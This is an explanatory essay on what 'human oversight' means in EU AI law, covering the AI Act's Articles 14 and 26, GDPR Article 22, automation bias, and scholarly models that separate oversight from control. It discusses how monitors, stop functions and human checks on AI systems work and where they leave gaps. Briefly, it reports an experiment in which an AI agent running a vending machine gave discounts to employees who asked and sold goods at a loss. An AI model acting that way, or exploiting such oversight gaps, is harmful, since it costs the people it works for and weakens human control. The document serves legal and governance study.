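# What human oversight means in AI regulation: oversight, control and intervention

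## The laws and the vocabulary

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system while it is in use and act when something goes wrong. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California have written some human role into their rules for automated systems. They call it "human oversight", "human intervention" or sometimes "human control", and mostly leave the terms undefined. The two main texts are the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

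The terms oversight, control and intervention overlap in a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data and, under the AI Act, their AI systems. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment form for those institutions. Its title refers to human intervention, but its opening text is about human oversight. The EDPS calls human oversight "one important control" and defines it as the active involvement of people who supervise a system, assess its outputs and, where necessary, intervene by overriding, suspending or disregarding them. In the next paragraph, the EDPS defines human oversight again, as a set of measures to minimise negative effects on individuals during and after the system's operation.

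The three words fit together loosely. Intervention is something an overseer may do, and oversight is one kind of control, if "control" has its auditor's sense of a safeguard that an organisation puts in place. The two definitions of oversight are harder to reconcile. Under the first, oversight is something people do to particular outputs. Under the second, a yearly audit of the logs would seem to qualify, since it limits harm afterwards. The EDPS also notes that both EU data protection law and the AI Act provide for "human intervention", but then declines to determine where the law mandates "human oversight". These distinctions matter little in the EDPS's form, which is not intended as a compliance test, but they matter a good deal in a statute.

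Suppose a program for sorting CVs wrongly marks a qualified applicant for rejection. In one firm, a recruiter has to review the case before any letter goes out, and she catches the mistake. In another, the letter goes out, the applicant complains, and a recruiter reverses the decision, perhaps after someone else has taken the job. In a third, nobody notices until an annual review reveals a pattern of bad rejections, for which the head of personnel has to answer. All three firms could say they have human oversight, but their costs and the applicant's prospects differ greatly. When a law requires "oversight", must a person be able to prevent harm, correct it, or only detect it and answer for it?

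### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next, and their duties, which include human oversight, are the strictest for any systems that firms may lawfully sell. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the many remaining systems.

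The Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or is itself such a product, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. Annex I lists the relevant product laws. The second is when the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams, or produces the credit score on which a bank refuses a loan. A provider can still argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight duty then no longer applies, but the provider must document its assessment and register the system.

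The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems mainly between two parties. The provider is whoever builds an AI system or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. If a software company sells a CV-sorting program to an employer who uses it, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A firm that builds such a program for its own use is both provider and deployer.

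These roles can also change. An employer that uses a general-purpose writing assistant to rank job applicants may turn it into a high-risk system. If so, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duty to design for oversight. Under the rules as amended in 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

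Article 14 of the EU AI Act is devoted to human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page places it in Chapter III, Section 2, which sets the requirements for high-risk systems, alongside those on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, and accuracy and security. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, providers must design these systems to be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while someone is using them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

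The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It therefore protects anyone a high-risk system might harm, including surgical patients and rejected applicants. But it gives none of them a right to request human intervention. The article regulates how a product is designed, so an affected person (the person about whom the system produces an output or a decision) benefits from it only indirectly.

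### The GDPR

The GDPR, by contrast, starts from the person. It binds the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and protects the data subject, the person whom the data concern. The relevant provision is Article 22, on decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way.

Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that Article 22 is worded as a right but operates as a general prohibition. A controller must have a human review a decision before it becomes final unless one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest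 the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Human involvement therefore comes before the decision under the prohibition but after it under the exceptions, and then commonly only because the data subject has asked.

An employer that sorts CVs by machine is both a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. The AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from special provisions on data for detecting bias and on regulatory test environments. Article 22 of the GDPR puts no duty on the software company as a seller, even though the program's design may determine whether a recruiter can see why it gave an applicant a low score.

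The laws also apply under different conditions. Article 22 applies when no human had a real part in the decision, whether the automation is a neural network or a simple rule in a spreadsheet. Article 14 applies because of the AI system's purpose, however many people are involved. An employer that gives a recruiter a real say in its hiring decisions takes those decisions out of Article 22, but its hiring program remains high-risk, so Article 14 still requires human oversight.

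### When the duties start

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, while Article 14 of the AI Act does not. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, its general starting date, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was signed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The new dates depend on how a system came to be classed as high-risk and when it first reached the market.

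| High-risk system | When the oversight requirement applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Through machinery law, under rules that must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
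| The same, where intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the fourth row covers a type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same unchanged design. A CV-sorting program that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay in private use for years without ever having to meet Article 14.

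The legislators gave the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities as their reason. The standards matter because a firm that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for this work in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so firms planning their oversight arrangements do not yet have an official technical standard for them.

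The amendment changes neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the Act, so whatever was unclear about human oversight in 2024 is still unclear.

Some of the provisions around Article 14 did change. By August 2027, the Commission must specify when product systems may be exempted from particular requirements, including those on oversight, because other EU product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. It may do this only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Machinery is no longer covered by the main regime, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation. The Commission's future guidelines are to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, which should help deployers.

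The general duty on staff knowledge has become weaker. In 2024, Levitina could still describe the Act as ensuring that overseers had sufficient "AI literacy", a working understanding of AI systems and their risks. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still separately requires overseers to be competent and trained, so their competence now depends more on that article.

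### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the debate about these laws uses a vocabulary that is older than the AI Act. It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group that the Commission set up, which published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The guidelines list "human agency and oversight" as one of seven requirements. According to the summary in ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, organisations can achieve oversight through "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches". The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in a case, produces an output and moves on to the next.

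With a **human in the loop**, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, and in the strict form every decision requires that person's contribution. The recruiter opens each application with the program's score beside it, and no rejection is sent until she confirms it. The Group thought human intervention in every cycle was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A system that handles thousands of cases an hour is an obvious example.

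A **human on the loop** can correct or stop a process that otherwise runs without them. Here the program sends the rejections itself, even when the recruiter is away. She watches the running totals on a screen and can halt the batch if, for example, the program starts to reject every applicant from one school. The Group also used the term for a person's ability to intervene while the system is still being designed, which is a different activity from monitoring it in use.

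The **human in command** decides whether and how people use the system, without following each output. For example, the director of personnel allows the program for warehouse jobs, forbids it for apprenticeships, and withdraws it when complaints mount up, perhaps without ever reading an application. The Group gave this role the broadest view, which includes the system's economic, social and legal effects.

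The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" are a poor match for the three possible meanings of oversight: preventing harm, correcting it, and detecting and answering for it. The terms describe a person's position, but much depends on what the person can do from there. A recruiter who has to confirm four hundred rejections in a morning is in the loop and will prevent very little harm. A colleague on the loop may prevent more if each letter is held for an hour before it goes out and there is time to read the doubtful ones.

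The human's position matters under the GDPR. Letters to job applicants that go out without anyone's approval look like solely automated decisions, but if a recruiter has a real say over each letter, Article 22 does not apply. Under the AI Act, a provider cannot show that it complies merely by saying that its system has a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. Those terms come from the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, which were voluntary, and none of them appears in Article 14.

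## What Article 14 of the AI Act requires and what it leaves undefined

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, but the Act does not define the term. Article 3, the Act's list of definitions, has entries for "provider", "deployer" and "AI literacy" but none for oversight. The term's meaning has to come from what Article 14 requires of providers and from the shorter provisions on deployers in Article 26. The word "control" occurs only once in Article 14's five paragraphs, in the phrase "border control", and "intervene" occurs once, as something an overseer must be able to do.

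### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires systems to be designed for effective oversight, which includes giving them "appropriate human-machine interface tools". A CV-sorting program that hid its scores from the recruiter overseeing it would breach this paragraph, however diligent she was.

The second paragraph says that oversight should aim to reduce risk, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore partly meant to catch what testing misses. The aim also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, a company that sells software for shortlisting job applicants can foresee that some busy employers will send rejections straight from the ranking, and it has to account for this in its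 design.

Much of the academic literature gives oversight a different purpose, preserving human autonomy, and the Expert Group's guidelines also connected oversight with autonomy. The article *Better together* points out that the AI Act does not state that purpose. The choice of purpose can affect how one reads the rest of Article 14. If oversight exists to keep decisions in human hands, a human veto is worth having even when the human is often wrong, but a veto that makes outcomes worse is hard to justify if oversight exists to reduce risk.

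Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, hiring software might block a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, or the provider might instruct employers in the manual to have someone read every rejected application. Article 26 obliges employers to follow the manual, but the built-in block protects applicants even when employers do not.

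Article 14's reference to autonomy suggests that the more a system does by itself, the more oversight it needs. Griesel and Matschak (2025) draw that inference in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, but they also observe that the Act contains no scale for measuring a system's automation. They worked from the provisional text of early 2024, which matches the adopted text on these points.

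Recital 73 goes a little further than Article 14. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation without creating duties. Under Recital 73, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has built-in operational constraints that it cannot override. Article 14 does not mention such constraints. For instance, a hiring program might be unable to reject anyone whose CV it had failed to read in full.

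### The five abilities

Article 14(4) contains most of the Act's detail on what oversight involves. The provider must supply the system so that the people the deployer assigns to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The table groups these into knowing, intervening and controlling, which are not the Act's own categories.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a recruiter | Kind |
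|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation | She knows that the program handles foreign diplomas badly, and she notices when their scores drop | Knowing |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She remembers that a low score may put her off a good candidate | Knowing |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 40 means a weak match with the advertisement, not a weak candidate | Knowing |
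| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She invites a candidate whom the program rejected | Intervening |
| (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | She stops the program before it sends the remaining letters | Controlling |

The categories overlap. Monitoring under (a) includes "detecting and addressing" anomalies, and addressing an anomaly already requires action. The power under (d) not to use the system "in any particular situation" is a form of control, since the recruiter who sets the program aside prevents it from affecting that case. Point (e) uses "intervene" for an action that affects more than a single output. The last two rows still differ, because an override applies to a result that already exists, while a stop prevents further results.

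Human oversight under Article 14 therefore includes understanding a system, correcting its output and stopping it. A recruiter with only the first three of the five abilities could understand the system but could not override its output or stop it. Whether a provider could ever lawfully leave her in that position depends on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which govern all five abilities.

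The legislators changed several of these abilities during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to fully understand the system's capacities and limitations. Parliament preferred a sufficient understanding, and the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Griesel and Matschak see this as a concession to practicality, because nobody can fully understand a partly autonomous system. They are less sure about the "interpretation tools and methods available" in (c). It would be odd for the legislators to have meant to accept outdated tools, but the wording might cover an old method that still gives correct interpretations.

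The final version also changed the stop function, requiring only that the system can come to a halt "in a safe state", because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. Griesel and Matschak note that switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery could be fatal. Parliament had also wanted an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. Griesel and Matschak regret that the final version omits this exception, because they think human intervention is sometimes undesirable when a decision needs great precision or speed.

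### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a spectator to a list of banned fans, the stewards must wait for both confirmations before turning him away. According to the recital, one of the two may be the person who operates the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks.

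The requirement that two people confirm a match is the only part of Article 14 that makes a human act a condition for using an output. Even this is formally a rule about the provider's measures, which must "ensure" that the deployer does not act before the match is confirmed. A provider could comply by keeping each match locked until two people have logged in and confirmed it.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception covers cases where a second person's check might matter most. The other four paragraphs of Article 14 still apply. Under a rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who search recorded footage with such systems may not take a decision with adverse legal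 effects on a person based solely on the system's output. An exempt police force therefore still needs something besides the match to take such a decision, but the rule does not specify what or how much.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires human confirmation before an output has any effect, but only for one type of system. That makes it hard to read the same requirement into the general wording that applies to all the others. Griesel and Matschak reach a similar view from the drafting history. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed human validation before an output takes effect as a possible oversight measure, but neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's made it a requirement.

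### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 regulates the product. Its use falls under Article 26, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the "necessary support". For the recruiter, competence might mean that she can judge an application without the score, and authority might mean that she can reverse a rejection without asking the head of sales. Support presumably includes enough time to do the job. The Act does not spell out any of this, and how much is "necessary" depends on the circumstances.

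Firms tend to read the provision narrowly. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who is accountable for the system, but not whether that person has been trained or has the authority to overrule it.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures that the provider has indicated. Parliament's stricter version, as Griesel and Matschak recount, would have required deployers with control over a high-risk system to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14 itself and give the overseers the necessary resources. The adopted text drops the reference to Article 14 and mentions "support" instead of resources.

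### What people must oversee

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined the Commission's 2021 proposal by asking who is to oversee what, and when. The final text differs in places, but these three questions are still a good way to organize its gaps.

Article 14 is sometimes about overseeing the system and sometimes about overseeing its outputs. Its first paragraph is about the system. Of the five abilities, monitoring and stopping concern the system's operation, while interpreting and overriding concern particular outputs. A recruiter who reads every application beside its score is overseeing outputs, and a colleague who examines the rejection rates each month is overseeing the system. Because the overseer must be able to override an output "in any particular situation", providers need to give her access to individual cases, but Article 14 has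 no rule on whether she must look at all of them.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement, make this gap more serious. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small office vending machine. Over a month, the agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. With no single faulty output to correct, someone approving each sale might have found every discount reasonable, while someone reading only the monthly accounts would have discovered the loss too late to prevent it. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents will not be either. When an agent does fall under Article 14, the provider has to decide whether its overseers should monitor individual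 steps, results or both.

It is also difficult to know what counts as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives an example from hiring. A provider states that its program treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the program selects three women and four men. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's 40%, which fails the provider's test, yet the employer may still judge the selection fair. Passing the test would not settle the matter either, because the overseer has to protect fundamental rights and must therefore consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context. The duty to help the overseer "correctly interpret" an output depends on there being a correct interpretation, which is much easier to establish for a misread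 diploma than for unfairness.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in the fourth paragraph of Article 14 adds uncertainty to these requirements. The third paragraph lists the relevant factors, which are risk, autonomy and context, but Griesel and Matschak complain that the fourth does not explain "appropriate" or "proportionate". On a narrow reading, the phrase affects only how a provider secures each ability, so an industrial robot gets a physical stop button and a scoring program gets a pause function. On a broader reading, the provider may leave an ability out. The maker of exam-marking software might argue that a program that marks one batch a year needs no stop function, since teachers can discard the marks before anyone sees them. That argument seems fair, but it would be much weaker for the power to override a credit score, because it is difficult to see how anyone could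 oversee the system effectively without it. Griesel and Matschak expect the leeway to be limited because Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act treats as high-risk.

### When people must oversee it

Article 14 requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". This could mean that someone must be watching whenever a system runs, or only that the means of oversight must be available throughout. Recital 73 refers to addressing a system's impacts over its whole lifecycle, which is a longer period.

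The 2020 White Paper was more concrete than Article 14. It mentioned validation in advance, human review after a decision has taken effect, real-time monitoring with the power to deactivate the system, and limits set at the design stage, which might make a system hand a decision over to a human. Article 14 includes elements of several of these options but does not choose between them. An overseer can "disregard" an output only before anyone has acted on it, but can "reverse" it afterwards. The stop function is useful only if someone is close enough to use it.

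Suppose a hiring program rejects an applicant at two in the morning and sends the letter a minute later. The recruiter arrives at nine, sees the mistake and reverses it. She has the override that Article 14(4)(d) requires, and the program has a stop function, but nobody was there to use it. The wording of Article 14(1) leaves open whether the system was "effectively overseen" during its use. It probably was if oversight includes correcting mistakes, provided that the reversal restores the applicant's chances, but it was not if oversight means preventing them.

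Griesel and Matschak also find it an open question whether oversight must happen in real time or whether this depends on the system. They think the legislators missed a chance to regulate the frequency and scope of human involvement in particular sectors, as the European Law Institute, a legal research body, had suggested. A single rule for both surgical robots and CV programs would have been too strict for one or too lax for the other, which may be why the Act has none, but sectoral rules might have worked.

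### Who must oversee it

The final text of Article 14 requires overseers to be natural persons. The Commission's proposal was less clear, because it left some of the measures to the "user" of the system, a term that included companies, and its German version referred to "Personen", which in legal language can also mean legal persons. In the second round of Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, a second AI agent acted as "CEO", and the results in the company's own offices improved considerably. Under Article 14, such an agent could help a human overseer but not replace her.

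Apart from the two-person rule, the Act sets no minimum number of overseers, and Griesel and Matschak find it unclear whether a deployer may give the task to an outside firm. They also question how well the provider's choices will suit the people who oversee the system. When it manages risks, the provider must give "due consideration" to the technical knowledge and experience it can expect of the deployer. Griesel and Matschak, citing Enqvist among others, regard this duty as easy to satisfy, because a reasonable estimate is apparently enough and the provider does not have to investigate. If the estimate is wrong, an employer may receive a system that its recruiters cannot oversee.

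The largest gap is the lack of a duty to act. The provider must enable the overseers and the deployer must appoint them, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) obliges the appointed person to look at an output, override it or press the stop button. The recruiter could have the training, the authority and a well-designed screen, notice a wrong rejection and let it stand. On the wording of these provisions, it is hard to identify a breach, because the provider has done what Article 14 requires and the employer has assigned a competent person.

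Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a hiring system tell the employer to review every rejection, an employer whose staff do not do so is in breach. The provider therefore determines how much the employer must do, which partly supports Enqvist's concern that the Act places too much trust in providers to secure the means of oversight.

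Article 26(5) contains an express duty to act. Deployers must monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights under Article 79, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. But this duty binds the organisation and concerns the use of the system as a whole. A pattern of bad rejections of job applicants might trigger it, but a single wrong rejection probably would not, even if the applicant lost a job because of it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law firm newsletter In Principle, contrasts with good reason the Act's clear call for oversight with its unclear duties for those who use AI systems.

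### Whom the automation-bias clause binds

The second of the five abilities, awareness of automation bias, shows how the division of duties between provider and deployer can go wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only this one, although overseers may also be prone to others, such as confirmation bias or algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. The clause was in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and Laux and Ruschemeier found nothing in the legislative history to explain why legislators singled out automation bias.

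As worded, the clause binds providers, who must supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency. However, the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, as do many of its suspected causes, including fatigue, workload, training and whether people are accountable for the result. The provider controls the interface and the instructions but cannot prevent an employer from giving one recruiter four hundred rejections to confirm in a morning.

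Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by interpretation. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that what is necessary should depend on Article 14, which singles out automation bias by name. Deployers should therefore also have to enable awareness of the bias insofar as they control its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier present this reading as possible and plausible, but don't claim that the text compels it.

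The drafting history provides a counterargument. Parliament wanted to bind deployers expressly to Article 14, but the final text does not do so. Parliament also proposed that providers should make overseers specifically aware of automation and confirmation bias. According to Griesel and Matschak, that idea survived only in modified form, in the general duty on AI literacy, which has become weaker since 2026. A court could infer either that the legislators decided against binding deployers in this way or that they thought Article 26(2) was sufficient. The second inference fits the Act better, because it would be odd to train overseers without covering the one bias the Act names, but the text does not settle the question.

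Even for providers, it is unclear how much the clause requires. The overseer only has to be "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias, which might suggest that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot know whether it has enabled anything. They want the clause to require measures that reduce the bias. This is a sensible view of the clause's purpose, but it fits the wording less well, since a lighter workload, for example, may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it.

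Overcorrection is also a risk. Providers who fear liability may fill their interfaces with doubts about the output, and overseers may start to reject good recommendations. Those errors would harm both the deployer and the people whose cases are decided wrongly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias could reflect a choice to prioritize human autonomy even if this leads to some human error. If so, the clause is hard to reconcile with the second paragraph of Article 14, whose stated aim is to reduce risk.

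Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows that automation bias was the cause. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what information the overseers received or look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of their decisions.

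The automation-bias clause also does not cover some systems for which it might be useful. A provider can exempt a system with a sensitive use from the high-risk rules if, for example, the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. A person may still defer to such a system because of automation bias, but Article 14 no longer applies once the provider has concluded that the system is not high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider the automation-bias clause before they rely on the exemption.

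### "Contrôle humain"

The English text is only one of the Act's official versions. The French term for human oversight is "contrôle humain", which looks to an English reader like a demand for human control. The term also appears in a list of the requirements for high-risk systems, in a French-language EU document on the French Senate's website. The German version uses "menschliche Aufsicht", or human supervision, and the Spanish uses "supervisión humana".

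The French word "contrôle" is wider than the English "control". It can mean having power over something or checking it, as when an inspector checks tickets on a train. The French text of the Act, published by the Council of the European Union, often uses it in the sense of checking. Article 30 refers to arrangements by which a body that certifies products is "régulièrement contrôlé" (regularly checked) so that it continues to meet its requirements. Under Article 36, a certifying body whose authorisation is suspended may have to show that it can continue to "contrôler" the certificates it has issued. If it cannot, another body takes over these "fonctions de surveillance" (monitoring functions). Here "contrôle" means something close to monitoring, not steering.

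All official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and in *CILFIT* (1982) the Court of Justice of the European Union held that interpreting EU law involves comparing them. When they diverge, neither a single version nor a simple majority of versions prevails. In *Bouchereau* (1977), the Court held that the versions must be interpreted uniformly, based on the purpose and general scheme of the rules to which the provision belongs. A provider that sells the same program in Lyon and Hamburg therefore has the same duty in both cities.

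Article 14 aims to reduce risk, and its scheme includes the five abilities. Together, this purpose and scheme rule out reading "contrôle" as mere inspection, because someone who only inspects a system does not need to be able to stop it. They also do not support reading it as complete command over the system, since the overseer needs to understand only the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and each ability applies only as far as it is appropriate and proportionate. Between these two readings, the French word is as open to interpretation as the English "oversight".

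## Oversight and control: one idea or two

Article 14 of the AI Act places understanding a system, correcting its outputs and stopping it under human oversight. Some researchers think oversight and control are different jobs, and that a firm can do one well while neglecting the other. Others see control as part of oversight. A separate debate, which began with weapons, asks what would make human control "meaningful". The choice of words affects what firms do. An employer who takes oversight to mean checking afterwards will appoint an auditor, while one who takes it to include control will give a recruiter the power to hold back a rejection letter.

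### Separating the two terms

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue in detail for separating oversight from control. They use "supervision" as a collective name for both, then try to distinguish them.

A 2017 study of boards of directors by Cullen and Brennan found that some writers use "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan defined control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as watching over what others do without doing it oneself. In a company, the managers who set prices and sign contracts have control, and a board that reads their monthly reports has oversight. The board may respond to what it reads, for example by replacing a manager, but it works through other people.

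Manheim and Homewood then add time and organisational level, using a grid that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum developed for autonomous weapons. Supervision can take place before, during or after a system's use. It can work through the technology, the people who operate it, or governance, meaning the policies and bodies above both. They count supervision as control only if it happens before or during use and works through the technology or its operators, and they count the rest as oversight. The table applies the grid to a CV-sorting program.

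| Level | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Control: a rule that the program may not reject a CV it cannot read | Control: an automatic block on batches with unusual scores | Oversight: a search of the logs for scoring errors |
| People operating it | Control: a procedure for shutting the program down | Control: a recruiter who approves each rejection | Oversight: a review of last month's rejections |
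| Governance | Oversight: a policy on which jobs the program may handle | Oversight: a committee that hears about problems | Oversight: an investigation by a regulator |

The two terms also differ in purpose. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight detects them, remedies them or gives people a reason to prevent the next one. If a recruiter blocks a wrong rejection, the applicant is not harmed. A complaints procedure can only correct the rejection afterwards, and a fine for the employer may help later applicants but not this one.

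On Manheim and Homewood's view, then, any oversight meant to prevent harm depends on control. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release, counts as oversight because it finds faults. But finding a fault does not remove it, so someone still has to exercise control by changing the program or restricting its use.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish active from passive oversight. In active oversight, people monitor a system in real time and step in. In passive oversight, nobody watches continuously, but an alarm may alert someone, a person may appeal against a decision, or investigators may study an accident. Late review is still useful, because banks can reverse some fraudulent payments that they failed to stop, and a published accident report can warn other firms. Manheim and Homewood therefore see a strong argument against allowing firms to keep accidents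 secret or to settle them without admitting fault.

The distinction between oversight and control is most useful when a system is fast. Nobody can follow a car's fuel injection as it runs, so engineers have to fix its limits beforehand. If harm arrives sooner than a person can understand the problem and react, paying someone to monitor the system won't prevent it, and only a limit set in advance will.

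The line between oversight and control is less clear than the grid suggests. Active oversight takes place during use and at the operating level, which the grid assigns only to control. Manheim and Homewood treat the watching as oversight that triggers control. A recruiter who notices a bad batch of rejections is overseeing the program, and when she stops it a second later, she is controlling it. A ban on using the program for apprenticeships raises the opposite problem. It prevents every failure in that use, but it is a governance decision and so counts as oversight.

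An example from Manheim and Homewood shows that whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control can depend on how the system is described. Suppose a worker checks the products that come off an automated line and removes the faulty ones. If the line and the worker are treated as separate systems, she oversees production and remedies its failures. If they are treated as a single system, it has a human in the loop and she is part of its control. Manheim and Homewood leave the classification to management, but they say it is not only a matter of words, because it can affect how a firm runs the system.

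### Grading a firm's supervision

Because the labels can shift, Manheim and Homewood emphasize documentation. For each method of supervision, a firm should record when it operates, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it needs, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Saying only that there is a human in the loop does not show that anyone supervises the system meaningfully.

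They also adapt a five-level maturity model, a scale for grading an organisation's practices, from one that Microsoft researchers developed for responsible AI. At the lowest level, a team does not define its risks and publishes nothing about its methods, and outsiders should regard any controls it claims as "safety-washing", or false assurance. At the third, it maps its risks and methods publicly and correctly but lacks a full process for monitoring all the important risks. At the fifth, it covers all appropriate risks, including those other firms have disclosed in similar systems, and publishes its measures before the system is used, even internally.

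None of the model's levels depends on whether a firm uses control or oversight. An employer could in principle reach the top level with careful audits after the fact, if these suited the risks. This makes the model flexible, but the distinction between control and oversight then has little effect on a firm's grade.

The same is true of a simple measure that Manheim and Homewood suggest, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose recruiters check half of all rejections, notice 60% of the wrong ones among them and reverse 90% of those they notice. If mistakes are equally common in the half that nobody checks, the recruiters correct 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, of all wrong rejections. The calculation shows which step is weakest, but it counts a reversal after a month the same as one made before the rejection letter goes out, so it misses the difference in timing that the separate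 terms were meant to capture.

### What separation would mean for Article 14

On these definitions, much of Article 14 concerns control. The clearest case is the two-person rule for biometric matches, which puts humans in the loop. The ability to stop the system is also control, since Manheim and Homewood give shutdown procedures as an example. The ability to disregard an output before it takes effect and the limits that the provider builds into the product are control too. Monitoring is active oversight, and reversing an output afterwards is remedial oversight. Control and oversight both require the remaining abilities, such as interpreting outputs correctly and staying aware of automation bias.

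The heading "human oversight" would then be partly inaccurate. This would matter little to a court, because the operative text lists what the overseer must be able to do, and a provider could not omit the stop function by arguing that stopping a system is control rather than oversight. But a firm that reads only the heading could wrongly conclude that an annual audit is enough.

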